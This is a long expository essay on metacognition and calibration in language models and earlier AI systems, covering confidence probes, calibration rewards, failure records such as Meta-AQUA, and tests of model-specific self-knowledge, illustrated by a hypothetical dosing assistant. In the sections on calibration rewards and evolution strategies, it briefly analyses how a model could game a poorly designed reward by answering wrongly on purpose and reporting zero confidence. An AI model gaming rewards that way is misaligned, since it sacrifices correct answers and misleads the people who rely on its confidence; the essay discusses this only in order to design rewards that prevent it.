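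The researchers tried two ways of producing the prediction. One added an extra output to the network, separate from the outputs that choose words. The other trained the model to write a percentage when asked how confidently it could answer. They hoped the written version would do much better on unfamiliar kinds of question, but it did not, and they left further work on it for the future.

### What ten models learned

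*LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer, 2026) examines what a model learns from this kind of training. The researchers used ten open models with 3 to 14 billion weights, from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Phi families, and three sources of multiple-choice questions. MMLU-Pro has about 12,000 exam questions on many subjects, and MedMCQA has about 120,000 on medicine. The researchers generated another 120,000 questions in arithmetic. They made four-option and ten-option versions of MMLU-Pro and the arithmetic questions, which gave five datasets in all.

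The models were tested on whole topics left out of their training. In medicine, they trained on subjects such as pharmacology and surgery and were tested on ophthalmology, physiology and skin. The arithmetic test, multiplication by a one-digit number, was much closer to the training questions, which included adding one-digit numbers and multiplying by two-digit ones.

The models answered without any written reasoning, so the researchers could read the probability of each option directly. They defined a model's accuracy on a question as the probability it gave to the right option. Output consistency measures how concentrated the probabilities are, whichever option they favour. For a question with $M$ options,

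$$\mathrm{Con}=1-\frac{H}{\log M},\qquad H=-\sum_{j=1}^{M}p_j\log p_j.$$

Consistency is 0 if all options are equally likely and 1 if one option has all the probability. Suppose the dosing assistant gives 97% to one of four doses and 1% to each of the others. Its consistency is about 0.88 whether or not the favoured dose is current, but its accuracy is 0.97 if that dose is current and 0.01 if it is out of date.

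To train the prediction, Yax and colleagues attached a probe to the end of the network and added small sets of adjustable weights inside it. They trained both to minimise the squared gap between the predicted accuracy $\hat{a}$ and the model's actual accuracy $a$:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat{a}-a)^2\big].$$

The printed formula also takes a square root, which does not change the ideal prediction. The actual accuracy came from the original model, because the modified copy could no longer answer questions. A hospital that used this method would have to run two versions of the network, one to give doses and one to predict whether those doses are right.

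Before training, the models' stated confidence was almost uncorrelated with their accuracy on the test topics (0.04). After training, the correlation was 0.73, and it improved for every model on every dataset. Some of this gain may come from replacing a written percentage with a probe, since probes often pick up information that a model's stated confidence lacks. Yax and colleagues acknowledge the change of format but point out that an untrained probe would have given arbitrary numbers.

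The models had not simply learned to predict their accuracy, though. On the medical test, the trained confidence of Qwen3.5-9B correlated more strongly with output consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). Its predictions were close for questions it nearly always got right, but far too high for many it nearly always got wrong. It never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the level of pure chance, although it did worse than chance on many questions because it kept choosing the same wrong option.

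The pattern reversed in arithmetic, where the same model's trained confidence had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. Across all ten models, confidence correlated more strongly with consistency in the medical and MMLU-Pro tests, by 0.12 on average, and more strongly with accuracy in arithmetic, by 0.27. But when models trained on arithmetic predicted their accuracy in medicine or on MMLU-Pro, their confidence again correlated more strongly with consistency.

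Yax and colleagues attribute the difference to how closely a test question resembles the training questions. They compared 38,581 test questions with their nearest neighbours in each training set. Confidence was closer to accuracy for questions near the training set and closer to consistency for those further away. The order of learning also fits this explanation, as confidence began to follow consistency early in training. With more training, it came to match accuracy almost perfectly on the medical questions the models had trained on, but it still followed consistency on the held-out topics.

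The probe sat at the end of the network, where the network computes answer probabilities, so it could have been copying them. To test this, the researchers retrained everything with the probe in the middle. Predictions got worse overall, with a correlation of 0.55, but still followed consistency. In arithmetic, accuracy's lead over consistency shrank from 0.27 to 0.02. Knowledge of past performance may depend on later parts of the network, though the study does not establish where either signal comes from.

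### Reading a state or learning a track record

Yax and colleagues interpret the two patterns as first-person and third-person self-assessment, respectively. In first-person self-assessment, a model reads from its own state how firmly it favours one answer. This works for any question, which would explain why it transfers so well. In third-person self-assessment, a model has learned from graded examples how often it is right on questions of a certain kind. An outside observer could learn this too by watching the model.

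The dosing assistant favours a superseded dose as firmly as a current one, so reading its own state would not help it catch the error, but learning its track record could. If the graded examples included many revised doses for one class of drug, training could teach the assistant that its answers about that class are often wrong, even when it favours them strongly. That lesson would probably not extend to another class, because the assistant would not have learned why its answers were wrong.

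If the graders take their answer key from guidelines of the same period as the training text, they will mark the old doses as right, and the training will make the assistant more confident in them. They would need a newer key to expose the error, and even then the assistant would learn only about revisions that came before that key.

The arithmetic result is somewhat encouraging because models learned to recognise problems on which they reliably chose a wrong option. But only one category was held out, and it lay between categories the models had trained on. The models may have learned which visible features of a problem, such as the number of digits, go with their mistakes. That would still be useful to a self-model, but it is much more limited than the ability to predict errors in a new subject.

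A model may be able to detect some of its confident errors if it can look at its answer again. In the experiment by Kumaran and colleagues, Gemma rejected about a third of its wrong quiz answers on a second look, and token probability did not predict which ones. Yax and colleagues suggest that a model may be unable to detect confident errors by introspection, because it has access to its beliefs but not to the truth. However, the models they trained had to make their prediction before answering.

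People may have a similar limitation. Yax and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Caziot and Mamassian, in which people's confidence in their perceptual judgements followed the consistency of those judgements more closely than their accuracy. The parallel is loose because that study defined consistency as the probability of giving the same answer again, not as the concentration of probability over a set of options.

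All ten models are small by current standards, and the researchers compressed their weights to fit on one processor. The questions were all multiple choice, and no model could reason in writing before it answered or made its prediction. A larger model that worked through a dosing question might recall that guidelines change and so lower its confidence, but the study does not test this.

### Rewarding the model that answers

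Yax and colleagues trained a separate copy of each network to make predictions. Other researchers train the answering model itself, and differ in what they reward. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, reward both correct answers and calibrated confidence. Park and colleagues reward both correct answers and correct replies to a separate question about whether the model knows the answer. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* chiefly rewards stated confidence that matches how consistently the model answers. It gives extra weight to responses where the model accurately judges how well the two match.

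| Study | Measure | Without the method | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues | Calibration error on the training task (lower is better) | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| | Calibration error on six other datasets | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Park and colleagues | Separation of known from unknown answers, five models | 0.04–0.64 | 0.89–1.02 |
| *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback* | Faithfulness, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.60 | 0.84 |
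| | Faithfulness, Qwen3-8B | 0.54 | 0.83 |

Damani and colleagues compare their model with one trained with ordinary right-or-wrong rewards. The other two teams compare their model with the same model before they trained it. The measures differ, so these numbers do not show which method is best.

#### Calibration rewards

Damani and colleagues had a model reason, give an answer, analyse its uncertainty and state a confidence $q$. Its reward was one point for a right answer, minus the squared error of its confidence:

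$$R=c-(q-c)^2,$$

where $c$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, the average reward works out as

$$\mathbb{E}[R]=p^2-(q-p)^2.$$

The best confidence is therefore $q=p$, which leaves $p^2$. This is largest for the answer most likely to be right, so the model gains nothing by giving up accuracy for calibration.

If the researchers had rewarded the model only for a small squared error in its stated confidence, it could have earned a perfect score by giving an answer it knew was wrong and stating zero confidence. Adding a point for right answers doesn't always prevent this. It fails with the logarithmic score, another standard measure, whose penalty grows without limit as confidence in a wrong answer approaches 100%. An answer with a 50% chance of being right, reported at 50%, would then earn $0.5+\ln 0.5\approx-0.19$ on average,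 less than the 0 earned by a deliberately wrong answer reported at 0%.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions whose answers depend on two paragraphs of text, and removed one or both paragraphs in two thirds of the examples. After training with ordinary rewards, the model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.50, no better than chance. The calibration reward raised this to 0.69 and lowered accuracy by less than a point. Some of the improvement may come from the model noticing that a paragraph is missing, which is a clue in the input. But AUROC also rose from 0.50 to 0.68 on six other datasets, where the researchers had not removed anything.

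The reward improved calibration much more than the extra analysis did. When the researchers asked the ordinarily trained model to analyse its uncertainty, its calibration error on the training task fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the calibration reward had an error of 0.09 even when they told it to skip the analysis. On unfamiliar tasks, its average error was 0.21, which is still large, and it sometimes gave high confidence to answers that could not all be right.

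#### Evolution strategies

Park and colleagues argue that their use of two separate conversations makes ordinary gradient-based training awkward, because a gradient cannot pass from one conversation to the other. Instead, they make many copies of the model with small random changes $\epsilon_i$ to all the weights, score each copy on both questions, and move the original towards the copies that did well:

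$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta+\frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat{F}_i\,\epsilon_i.$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $N$ is the number of copies, $\hat{F}_i$ is copy $i$'s score relative to the others, and $\alpha$ is the step size.

A copy earns one point for a right answer and another if its reply about whether it knows the answer matches the result. If it has probability $p$ of being right, replying "yes, I know" earns $2p$ on average and "no" earns 1, so it should say "yes" when $p$ is above one half. Without the point for right answers, a model could earn the other point every time by answering wrongly on purpose and saying "no".

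Their measure of separation applies the formula for $d'$ to these replies, comparing how often a model says "yes" when its answer is right with how often it says "yes" when its answer is wrong. Training on quiz questions raised Qwen2.5-3B's score from 0.29 to 1.02. GPT-5.2 scored 0.94 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.95, although both knew far more of the answers.

The ability also carried over to a new format, in which Park and colleagues asked only the factual question and let the model reply "I don't know". Qwen2.5-3B answered correctly, or declined when it would have been wrong, 78% of the time, up from 60%. Most of the improvement seems to depend on relatively few of the weights. In a smaller model, applying only the largest 10% of the weight changes raised separation from 0.20 to 0.75, compared with 0.93 when all the changes were applied.

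Another of their tests is less convincing than it seems. To rule out reliance on familiar names, they trained a model on facts about invented events, then trained its self-assessment on ordinary quiz questions. Separation on the invented facts rose from 0.20 to 0.65, which they take as evidence that the model consults its internal state. But the model answered 51.09% of these questions correctly, and its replies about whether it knew the answer were right for only 48.97%. Always replying "no" would have been right for 48.91%. These figures imply that the model replied "yes" to no more than about 3% of the questions. The higher separation therefore depends on very few replies, and the model replied "no" for nearly everything it had learned.

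#### Metacognitive feedback

The third method in the table aims at faithful calibration. The researchers estimate the model's internal confidence in each sentence of a response by checking how far other sampled responses agree with it. A sentence counts as faithful if the confidence the model attached to it is close enough to this estimate. The share of faithful sentences in a response is $F_{\text{actual}}$. The model also predicts this share, $F_{\text{pred}}$, and the quality of its prediction is

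$$Z=1-(F_{\text{pred}}-F_{\text{actual}})^2.$$

The training procedure generates a group of responses and reinforces those with above-average rewards. If a response is more faithful than the group average, the researchers multiply that margin by $1+Z$. The reward also covers correct answers, factual calibration and format.

The model thus has to judge how well its stated confidence matches its consistency, which is one level above judging its answer. The accuracy of this prediction has a rather small effect on the reward. If three of a response's four sentences are faithful, a perfect prediction of 75% doubles the lead, and a poor prediction of 25% still multiplies it by 1.75. Some of the benefit could therefore come simply from putting almost twice as much weight on faithful responses.

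The researchers report that the method outperforms standard reinforcement learning by up to 63%. The largest gain was on Qwen3-8B, where the standard version had a faithfulness score of 0.51, slightly worse than with no training. On Llama-3.1-8B, the standard version reached 0.77, and the feedback raised that by only 9%. The new method generalised well, as models trained on 2,000 quiz questions became more faithful on all ten test datasets, including mathematics.

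Greater faithfulness to internal confidence can reduce agreement with the facts. For Llama, internal confidence had a worse Brier score with the feedback (0.26) than with standard reinforcement learning (0.20). This method deliberately teaches a model to report its consistency, which the models of Yax and colleagues learned to do even though their training target was accuracy. Only the smaller parts of the reward that depend on correct answers would discourage an assistant trained this way from stating the superseded dose with high confidence.

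### Does training create the ability or connect it?

Training may mostly give a model a way to express information it already has. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models* tests this idea in Llama-3.1-8B with two tasks. One compares the model's stated confidence with how uncertain it is between the options when it answers in a separate run. In the other, the Delegate Game, the model decides whether to answer a question or hand it over. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) uses a game of the same name that discourages a model from judging a question by how hard it looks.

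After pretraining, Llama's stated confidence already matched its uncertainty better than chance, and later training improved the match. Training on the game alone also improved it, even though the model learned only from "answer" or "delegate" labels. A habit specific to the game would not explain this transfer. Altering activations along directions related to confidence changed the model's reports but mostly preserved the accuracy of its answers.

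These results help to explain why consistency tracking appears so early in Yax and colleagues' experiments. If the network already represents its uncertainty, a little training is enough to connect that representation to a report. It has no such representation of its track record to start from, so it has to use grades to learn where it tends to be wrong. But the Llama study compares confidence with the model's uncertainty between options, so it cannot show that training helps a model recognise errors it makes confidently.

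### When reasoning makes self-assessment worse

The survey by Liu and colleagues reports that Sha and colleagues found that training models to reason at length improved their answers but reduced their discrimination, the ability to tell their right answers from their wrong ones. Distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the written reasoning of a larger one, also reduced the smaller model's discrimination.

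*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) shows one way this could happen. As the open model gpt-oss-20b reasoned longer about a date, it went from "maybe in 2005" to fairly sure, but it was still wrong. With more reasoning, wrong answers tended to appear earlier and recur more often, frequently with invented supporting details. The model had no new evidence about the date, only more of its own text repeating that date.

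*Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (2025) found that, on tasks with several valid solutions, longer chains of reasoning went with lower rather than higher confidence. As the tasks became harder, models that reasoned at length became less confident, while models that reasoned briefly stayed confident even though they found fewer of the solutions. Looking for more solutions can reveal that a model's list is incomplete, but a model that never learned a date cannot find it by thinking longer.

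The two findings may also concern different properties. Lower confidence on harder tasks improves calibration, but it does not show that a model can tell which of its answers to equally hard questions are right. Damani and colleagues found that reasoning made the probability of their model's answer tokens much too high, with a calibration error of 0.36. Yet that probability separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better than the confidence they had trained, with an AUROC of 0.72 against 0.69.

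A hospital that replaced its dosing assistant with a smaller, distilled model would therefore need to test the new model's confidence as well as its doses, because it might give just as many correct doses but be worse at indicating which ones a pharmacist should check.

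## Keeping an explicit record of where a system fails

When a model learns its track record in training, that record is spread across its weights, so nobody can read it or correct a single entry. A hospital could instead keep the record outside the network, as a list of the conditions under which the model fails, the causes of those failures and their remedies. The harness would check this list before each answer.

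Suppose a pharmacist corrects one of the dosing assistant's answers. The harness has logged that the assistant recalled the dose without looking anything up, and the guideline is newer than the training text. The harness can then store a rule to look up every dose whose guideline is newer than the training text. Programs that keep such records mostly follow the same cycle. They log how they reached a result, detect that it differs from the expected one, identify the cause, store a rule or an example, and retrieve it next time.

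### A program that diagnosed its own mistakes

*Introspective multistrategy learning* (Cox and Ram, 1999) describes Meta-AQUA, an early program that went through all these steps. It read simple computer-generated stories and tried to explain why the characters acted as they did.

In one story, a police dog barks at a vase. This contradicted Meta-AQUA's stored knowledge that dogs bark only at people or animals that threaten them, and the program guessed that the vase had threatened the dog. As the story later explained, the dog barked because it had detected marijuana in the vase.

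Meta-AQUA logged each decision and the reasons for it. When the real explanation contradicted its guess, it stopped reading and looked for the cause. Several different faults can produce the same contradiction, so the program searched a library of general failure patterns and fitted one of them to its log. In the barking dog example, the pattern combined three faults.

| Fault | In the story | Repair |
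|---|---|---|
| Wrong knowledge | Dogs bark only at living things | Widen the definition to any physical object |
| Missing knowledge | Nothing about dogs that detect drugs | Generalise the new explanation and store it |
| Wrong retrieval | A vase brought up the "threat" explanation | File "threat" under living things and "detection" under containers |

Meta-AQUA files the two explanations by what the dog barks at, so it has to widen its definition of barking before it files them. To get the repairs in the right order, it passes them to a planning program, which orders them as it would the steps in a block-stacking puzzle.

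In a later story a dog barked at a refrigerator, and Meta-AQUA predicted contraband. It failed again when a dog barked at a rug with marijuana under it, because a rug is not a container. The program first attributed this failure to missing knowledge. When it tried to store the new explanation, it found the earlier one in memory, so it changed its diagnosis to failed retrieval. It then merged the two explanations and filed the result under hiding places.

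Cox and Ram tested the program on six sequences totaling 166 stories. They compared the full system with a version that made the same diagnoses but carried out the repairs in random order, and with a version that never learned. For each odd or interesting event, a version earned one point for asking a question, one for giving any answer and one for an answer the researchers judged correct. The full system averaged 94 points per sequence, the random-order version 76 and the version without learning 47.

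One sequence of 24 stories shows how much the order of repairs can matter. The full system gave 25 correct answers, the random-order version 7 and the version without learning 1. The random-order version went through 26 rounds of learning, compared with 8 for the full system. Badly ordered repairs can even be worse than none, since on one story the random-order version scored lower than the version without learning.

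These results support planning the repairs, but they do not measure the value of the diagnosis, because both learning versions had it. Cox and Ram left testing a version without diagnosis for later research. The stories also supplied the correct explanations, which real feedback often lacks. Meta-AQUA never checked whether a repair had worked, because the researchers had not implemented that step.

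A system that meets something unexpected must also decide whether to revise its own knowledge or change the world. In *Perpetual Self-Aware Cognitive Agents*, Cox (2005) connected Meta-AQUA to an agent that could act in a simple game. When a creature screams, Meta-AQUA attributes the scream to hunger, and the agent feeds the creature. Meta-AQUA could have treated the unexpected scream as a gap in its own knowledge, but Cox had hard-coded it to change the world instead. A dosing assistant would face a similar choice if its answer differed from a patient's chart. Either the assistant is out of date or somebody mistyped the chart, and the mismatch alone does not show which.

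### Noticing trouble without a full diagnosis

A system can benefit from noticing a failure it cannot explain. Anderson and Perlis built on this idea in *Logic, self-awareness and self-improvement* (2005), which proposes a "metacognitive loop" in which the system notes that something is wrong, assesses it, and guides a response into place. The response can be as simple as stopping and asking for help.

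*The metacognitive loop I* (Anderson, Oates and colleagues, 2006) describes a robot in a driving contest that ran into a fence it could not see. The robot kept trying to move forward until its operators shut it down to save the motors. If it had checked whether driving forward was changing its position as expected, it could have detected the problem without seeing the fence.

Keeping a log also makes some errors easy to correct. In one example, a user tells a dialogue program to send "the Boston train" to New York, and the program sends the wrong train. The user says no and repeats the order. The original program sends the same train again. The version with the loop has logged how it interpreted the phrase, so it can identify its choice of train as the likely mistake and pick another.

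Anderson and colleagues also tested the loop on a program that learned by trial and error where to find two rewards on an eight-by-eight grid. After 10,000 moves they abruptly changed the rewards. They tried 22 such changes, 20 times each. The loop helped more when the change was larger, but drastic responses to very small changes could make performance worse. Leaving aside computing costs, the loop is worthwhile if

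$$D\,V>F\,I,$$

where $D$ is the number of real problems it detects, $V$ is the average benefit of responding to one, $F$ is the number of false alarms, and $I$ is the average cost of an unnecessary response. If a justified response gains 50 points and an unnecessary one costs 10, five false alarms cancel out one success.

The loop would still miss a superseded dose that nobody checks, because nothing violates an expectation.

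### Rules for when a classifier is wrong

Some records store only the conditions under which errors occur, not the causes. *Probabilistic Foundations for Metacognition via Hybrid-AI* (Shakarian, Simari and Bastian, 2025) reviews one such method, called error detection and correction rules. The method takes a trained classifier, a set of labelled examples and a list of candidate conditions, and produces a set of readable rules.

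The running example is a program that labels cars by make and country. A detection rule might mark the label "Toyota" as wrong if the program has also labeled the car "US". A correction rule might then change "Toyota" to "Dodge". People choose the candidate conditions for these rules, and an algorithm finds which ones are associated with errors. The conditions can come from contradictory labels, expert knowledge, or disagreement with other models.

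Suppose the program labels 100 cars as Toyotas and is right about 80 of them. It has also given 20 of the 100 the label "US", and 14 of those 20 are not Toyotas. If the rule removes the Toyota label from all 20, then 74 of the remaining 80 labels are right. Precision, the share of a label's uses that are correct, rises from 80% to 92.5%. Shakarian and colleagues prove that the change is always

$$P^c-P=\frac{P(c)}{1-P(c)}\Bigl(P(\text{error}\mid c)-(1-P)\Bigr).$$

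Here $P$ and $P^c$ are the precision for one label before and after the rule, and $c$ is the condition. The probabilities on the right are for cars with that label. In the example this gives $0.25\times(0.7-0.2)=0.125$. Precision therefore improves exactly when errors are more common under the condition than overall.

The rule also removes six correct labels, so the program finds fewer of the real Toyotas. A correction rule may not make up for this. If only four of the 20 cars are Dodges, changing all 20 labels to "Dodge" replaces six correct labels with four. Shakarian and colleagues also prove that relabelling cannot raise the precision of the new label if that label is right less often for the flagged cars than for the cars that already had it. A system can thus accurately identify where it fails without having a better answer.

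The theorems do not show how well the method works in practice, and the earlier experiments that the paper reviews had mixed results. In one, rules based on disagreement between models found more of the correct labels than any single model did. In another, which sorted movement tracks into five classes, correction helped less.

### Robots that estimate their own competence

A robot can keep a similar record of how often its vision software is wrong. *Learning a metacognition for object perception* (2020) and *MetaCOG* (2021) present models that estimate how often an object detector misses things and how often it reports things that are not there. The models use those rates, along with the detector's reports from several video frames of each scene, to work out what is in the scene. The 2020 model learned the rates without anyone telling it which reports were right.

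For example, suppose a detector reports a chair in 90% of frames when there is one and in 60% when there is none. In one room, it reports a chair in six frames out of ten. If errors in different frames are independent, this result is about 22 times more likely in a room without a chair than in a room with one, even though a majority vote would favor a chair.

In tests on 35,000 simulated vision systems, the 2020 model identified objects more accurately than a majority vote. It also outperformed a version of itself with fixed error rates, so the improvement came from learning the rates. *MetaCOG* tested 40,000 simulated detectors, and its estimates were only slightly less accurate for the worst of them. But both models learn from reports that vary between frames. They would probably fail to catch a detector that reported the same nonexistent chair in every frame, much as asking the same question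 five times fails to reveal a superseded dose.

Another approach is to train a second model on the first one's mistakes. *Toward Artificial Metacognition* (Shakarian, 2026) cites an early example by Daftry and colleagues (2016), in which such a model predicted when a vision system would fail.

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, launched the Competency-Aware Machine Learning (CAML) programme, now complete, because it wanted machines to report the conditions under which they perform well. DARPA's *CAML* lists what the systems were to know about themselves: their abilities, the conditions under which they had learned those abilities, their strategies, and the situations each strategy suits. This comes close to the first two parts of a self-model, how an answer came about and when that process fails.

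DARPA's launch announcement, *Building Trusted Human-Machine Partnerships* (2019), describes a passenger choosing between two self-driving cars on a rainy night. The first can tell people from objects in such conditions with 90% accuracy, based on more than 1,000 attempts. The second has 99% accuracy, but from fewer than 100 attempts. The number of attempts shows how much evidence supports each accuracy figure. One error in 99 attempts is consistent with a true accuracy of about 95%, which is still above 90%, so the second car looks better if its attempts took place in similar conditions.

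*Measuring Competency of Machine Learning Systems and Enforcing Reliability* (Planer and Sierchio, 2022) reports results from a system that the defence company BAE Systems built for the programme. The system monitored a neural network that estimated the distance to obstacles from camera images. The researchers generated 80,000 simulated images, in conditions such as rain, snow and night, and trained the network on half of them.

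The monitoring system grouped the images into recurring conditions, using the network's accuracy and "strategy" (a group of similar activation patterns) on each image. For new images, the system predicted the network's strategy and performance. It could also detect a mismatch, such as the network using a strategy at night that it normally used only in sunshine.

*A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (2024) summarises the four measures of self-knowledge that CAML used. Planer and Sierchio give figures for three of them.

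| Measure | What it tests | BAE Systems result |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Whether the system has found everything that affects its competence | Above 95% |
| Correctness | Whether it knows the effect of each influence | 90% when predicting a single strategy |
| Fidelity | Whether it predicts its performance accurately | 80% from a broad summary of conditions, 99% from the full detail |
| Reliability | Whether it keeps to the stated level of performance | No figure |

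The drop from 99% to 80% matters because people would probably read the summary. The results also come from a single simulator, so they don't show whether the system would recognise a kind of weather that the simulator lacked. The system learned the network's competence from the network's own training images, on which networks usually do better than on new ones. According to *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, the measures were for agents that did not use their competence reports to improve at the task, so high scores show that the system describes its competence accurately but don't show that it drives more safely.

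### Records for language-model agents

With language models, the record can be ordinary sentences that the harness adds to a later prompt. In Reflexion, a 2023 method by Shinn and colleagues, an agent that fails at a task writes a note about what went wrong and receives it on its next attempt. In *Metacognitive Reuse* (Didolkar and colleagues, 2025), a model reviews its past reasoning and collects useful steps in a "behaviour handbook", each with a name and a short instruction. A handbook like this mainly records how to do things, so it could help a model reason well without recording when its answers are likely to be wrong.

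Error detection rules also work with language models. Shakarian describes a 2025 system in which a model turns written mathematics problems into equations. When a learned rule flags a likely error, a more powerful model corrects it. Only 48.8% of the flagged cases were errors, but the whole system was 87.7% accurate. A false alarm here usually leads only to an extra call to the stronger model, whereas in the car example it replaced a correct label. Shakarian gives no accuracy for the system without the rules, so the size of the gain is unclear.

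In Oh and Gobet's Monitor-Generate-Verify design, the system retrieves what it has stored about itself, the task and the available strategies before each answer, and combines this with a first impression of difficulty. It then chooses a strategy, carries it out, evaluates the result, and updates the store with the impression, the strategy and the outcome. The design does not specify how the update should work. Meta-AQUA used its library of failure patterns at this step, and without something similar the system would record that a strategy failed but not why.

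One part of the design could also make confident errors worse. In the version based on Nelson and Narens's account of study, the system divides its effort among items in inverse proportion to its confidence:

$$r_j=R\,\frac{1/m_j}{\sum_k 1/m_k},$$

where $R$ is the total effort available and $m_j$ is the confidence in item $j$. If the dosing assistant had a confidence of 0.9 in a superseded dose and 0.3 in a current one, it would spend a quarter of its effort on the first and three quarters on the second. A stored warning about revised drugs would help only if it lowered the first figure before the system divided its effort.

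### Records compared with weights

The main advantage of an explicit record is that people can inspect and change it. A pharmacist can read a rule about revised guidelines, delete it if it is wrong, or add a new one the day a guideline changes. Changing what a model learned about itself in training takes graded examples and another round of training. But if the harness only adds the rule to the prompt, the model may still ignore it and answer from memory, so it is safer for the harness to look up the dose itself.

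Neither kind of self-knowledge extends to new cases automatically. The models that Yax and colleagues trained to predict their accuracy mostly fell back on output consistency when the topic was unfamiliar. A written rule can cover a drug the assistant has never got wrong if it describes the condition broadly enough and the harness recognises that it applies. This can easily go wrong, as it did for Meta-AQUA with the rug. A rule filed under a drug's generic name could fail in the same way if a nurse typed the brand name.

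Explicit records can also preserve a mistaken diagnosis. In Epoch AI's pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra mistook failures caused by its own set-up for a finding about other models. If an agent saved such a conclusion as a lesson, later agents might treat it as established and never check the set-up. Careful reflection may not prevent this. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* points out that the data behind an agent's self-assessment come largely from its own version of the task, which may be wrong. A better safeguard is to test the diagnosis before storing it. Keeping the original log with each lesson would also let someone revise the lesson later.

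Finally, a record can become outdated when the model it describes is replaced. If the hospital replaces the dosing assistant with a model trained on newer text, the old list of revised drugs would trigger unnecessary lookups and miss any new weaknesses. Some entries are more likely to remain useful. The conflict between "Toyota" and "US" is a fact about cars, so it would still point to an error in a new classifier's labels, although perhaps less often. BAE Systems' strategy groups come from one network's activation patterns and would not apply to another network. The harness should store the model's version with every entry and, after a replacement, rerun the cases behind each rule before relying on it again.

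## Whether a model knows its own abilities or only what models find hard

Suppose the hospital adds a second dosing assistant from another company. The first is better at children's doses and the second at cancer drugs. Before each question, the harness asks both whether they can answer it correctly. Both reply "yes" for common painkillers and "no" for a drug that doctors stopped prescribing decades ago. These replies may predict errors fairly well, but they only give information about the questions. The hospital could swap them between the two assistants without losing any information, so they don't help it choose which assistant to ask.

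A good test of a model's self-assessment is to swap in another model's results. If the assessment predicts them as well as it predicts the model's own, it is not really about that model. This test is less strict than the privileged access that Singh and colleagues require, which excludes anything an outside observer could work out. For example, a log of a model's past errors passes the swapping test because it would predict another model's errors less well, but it gives no privileged access because anyone can read it.

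Moran and Whiting call the ability to pass this test individuated metacognition. They define it as a model's capacity to assess its own abilities item by item, without exercising them, in a way that is specific to that model and goes beyond any signal all models share.

### Twenty models and one scale of difficulty

They tested 20 models, ranging from Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on six benchmarks of 421 to 1,000 questions each. The benchmarks cover general knowledge, exam subjects, law, scientific programming and two levels of mathematics. They asked each model whether it could answer each question, yes or no, and separately had it attempt the question. The general knowledge questions came from SQuAD, a dataset that normally supplies a Wikipedia passage with each question. The researchers removed the passages and asked each model whether it could answer without them.

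The ordinary correlation between two models' yes-or-no replies can be low even when they agree about which questions are harder, because one model may say yes more readily than the other. Suppose two models rank 1,000 questions in the same order of difficulty, but one says yes to the easiest 300 and the other to the easiest 700. Their replies differ on the 400 questions in between, and the correlation is only 0.43. Moran and Whiting therefore use the tetrachoric correlation, which assumes that each model says yes when a hidden continuous signal crosses that model's own threshold, and estimates how closely the two models' signals correlate. In this example it would be 1.

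Factor analysis finds the smallest number of scales that could account for these correlations across all pairs of models. If every model had its own view of what it knew, accounting for the 20 models would take many scales. On SQuAD, a single scale accounts for about 55% of the variation, and the next one adds far less. The exam and legal questions need three or four. On these benchmarks, the models mostly respond to the same signs of difficulty and differ in how readily they say yes. That readiness is partly stable across subjects, since models that said yes more often about SQuAD also tended to do so about mathematics.

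Performance on SQuAD, like confidence, varies mainly along one scale, so a model could predict its own results fairly well just from how hard each question is for models in general. This works only if the two scales match. To check, Moran and Whiting gave every question a position on each scale and correlated the positions. They then repeated this for contested questions, meaning those that 10% to 90% of the models answered correctly and 10% to 90% said they could answer.

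| Benchmark | Correlation, all questions | Correlation, contested questions |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (general knowledge) | 0.59 | 0.23 |
| Omni-MATH (olympiad mathematics) | 0.43 | 0.08 |
| MMLU-Pro (exam subjects) | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| MATH (mathematics) | 0.21 | 0.00 |
| LegalBench (law) | 0.04 | −0.03 |

On SQuAD, confidence accounts for 35% of the variation in difficulty across all questions but only 5% across the contested ones. The models agree about questions that nearly all of them get right or nearly all get wrong, where a warning is least useful.

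Part of this fall comes from the selection, because dropping the extremes of two scales usually lowers the correlation between them, even if confidence follows difficulty equally well throughout. In one case, the correlation hardly fell (from 0.36 to 0.34) when the researchers asked models that had solved a MATH problem with help whether they could have solved it without help. The figures for mathematics and programming are exploratory because the data there violate an assumption of the tetrachoric method.

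### Which of two models will do better

The pairwise test is more direct. For each question $i$, let $c$ be 1 if a model says it can answer and 0 if not, and let $p$ be 1 if its answer is right and 0 if not. For two models A and B, the differences are

$$\Delta c_i=c_{A,i}-c_{B,i},\qquad \Delta p_i=p_{A,i}-p_{B,i}.$$

Kendall's $\tau$ measures how consistently the two differences go together, on a scale from −1 to 1. It is positive if the more confident model tends to do better. Averaged over all pairs of models, $\tau$ was 0.037 on SQuAD and 0.025 on Omni-MATH. These values are too far from zero to be due to chance, but too small to help much in choosing between two models.

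Even 0.037 overstates how much the models know about themselves. If model B declines every question and always says it cannot answer, the differences reduce to model A's own replies and results, so $\tau$ measures only A's ordinary discrimination. A large gap in accuracy can therefore produce a positive $\tau$ even when the models share only a sense of which questions are hard. When Moran and Whiting kept only pairs of models with similar accuracy, the effect disappeared on every benchmark except MATH.

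They also scrambled the comparison by pairing one model's reply and result on a question with another model's reply and result on a different question. Scrambling preserves how well each model's confidence fits its own results but removes whatever the two models share. On SQuAD, the scrambled pairs had a much higher $\tau$ than the real ones. When both models answer the same question, the subtraction cancels their shared estimate of its difficulty and leaves almost nothing.

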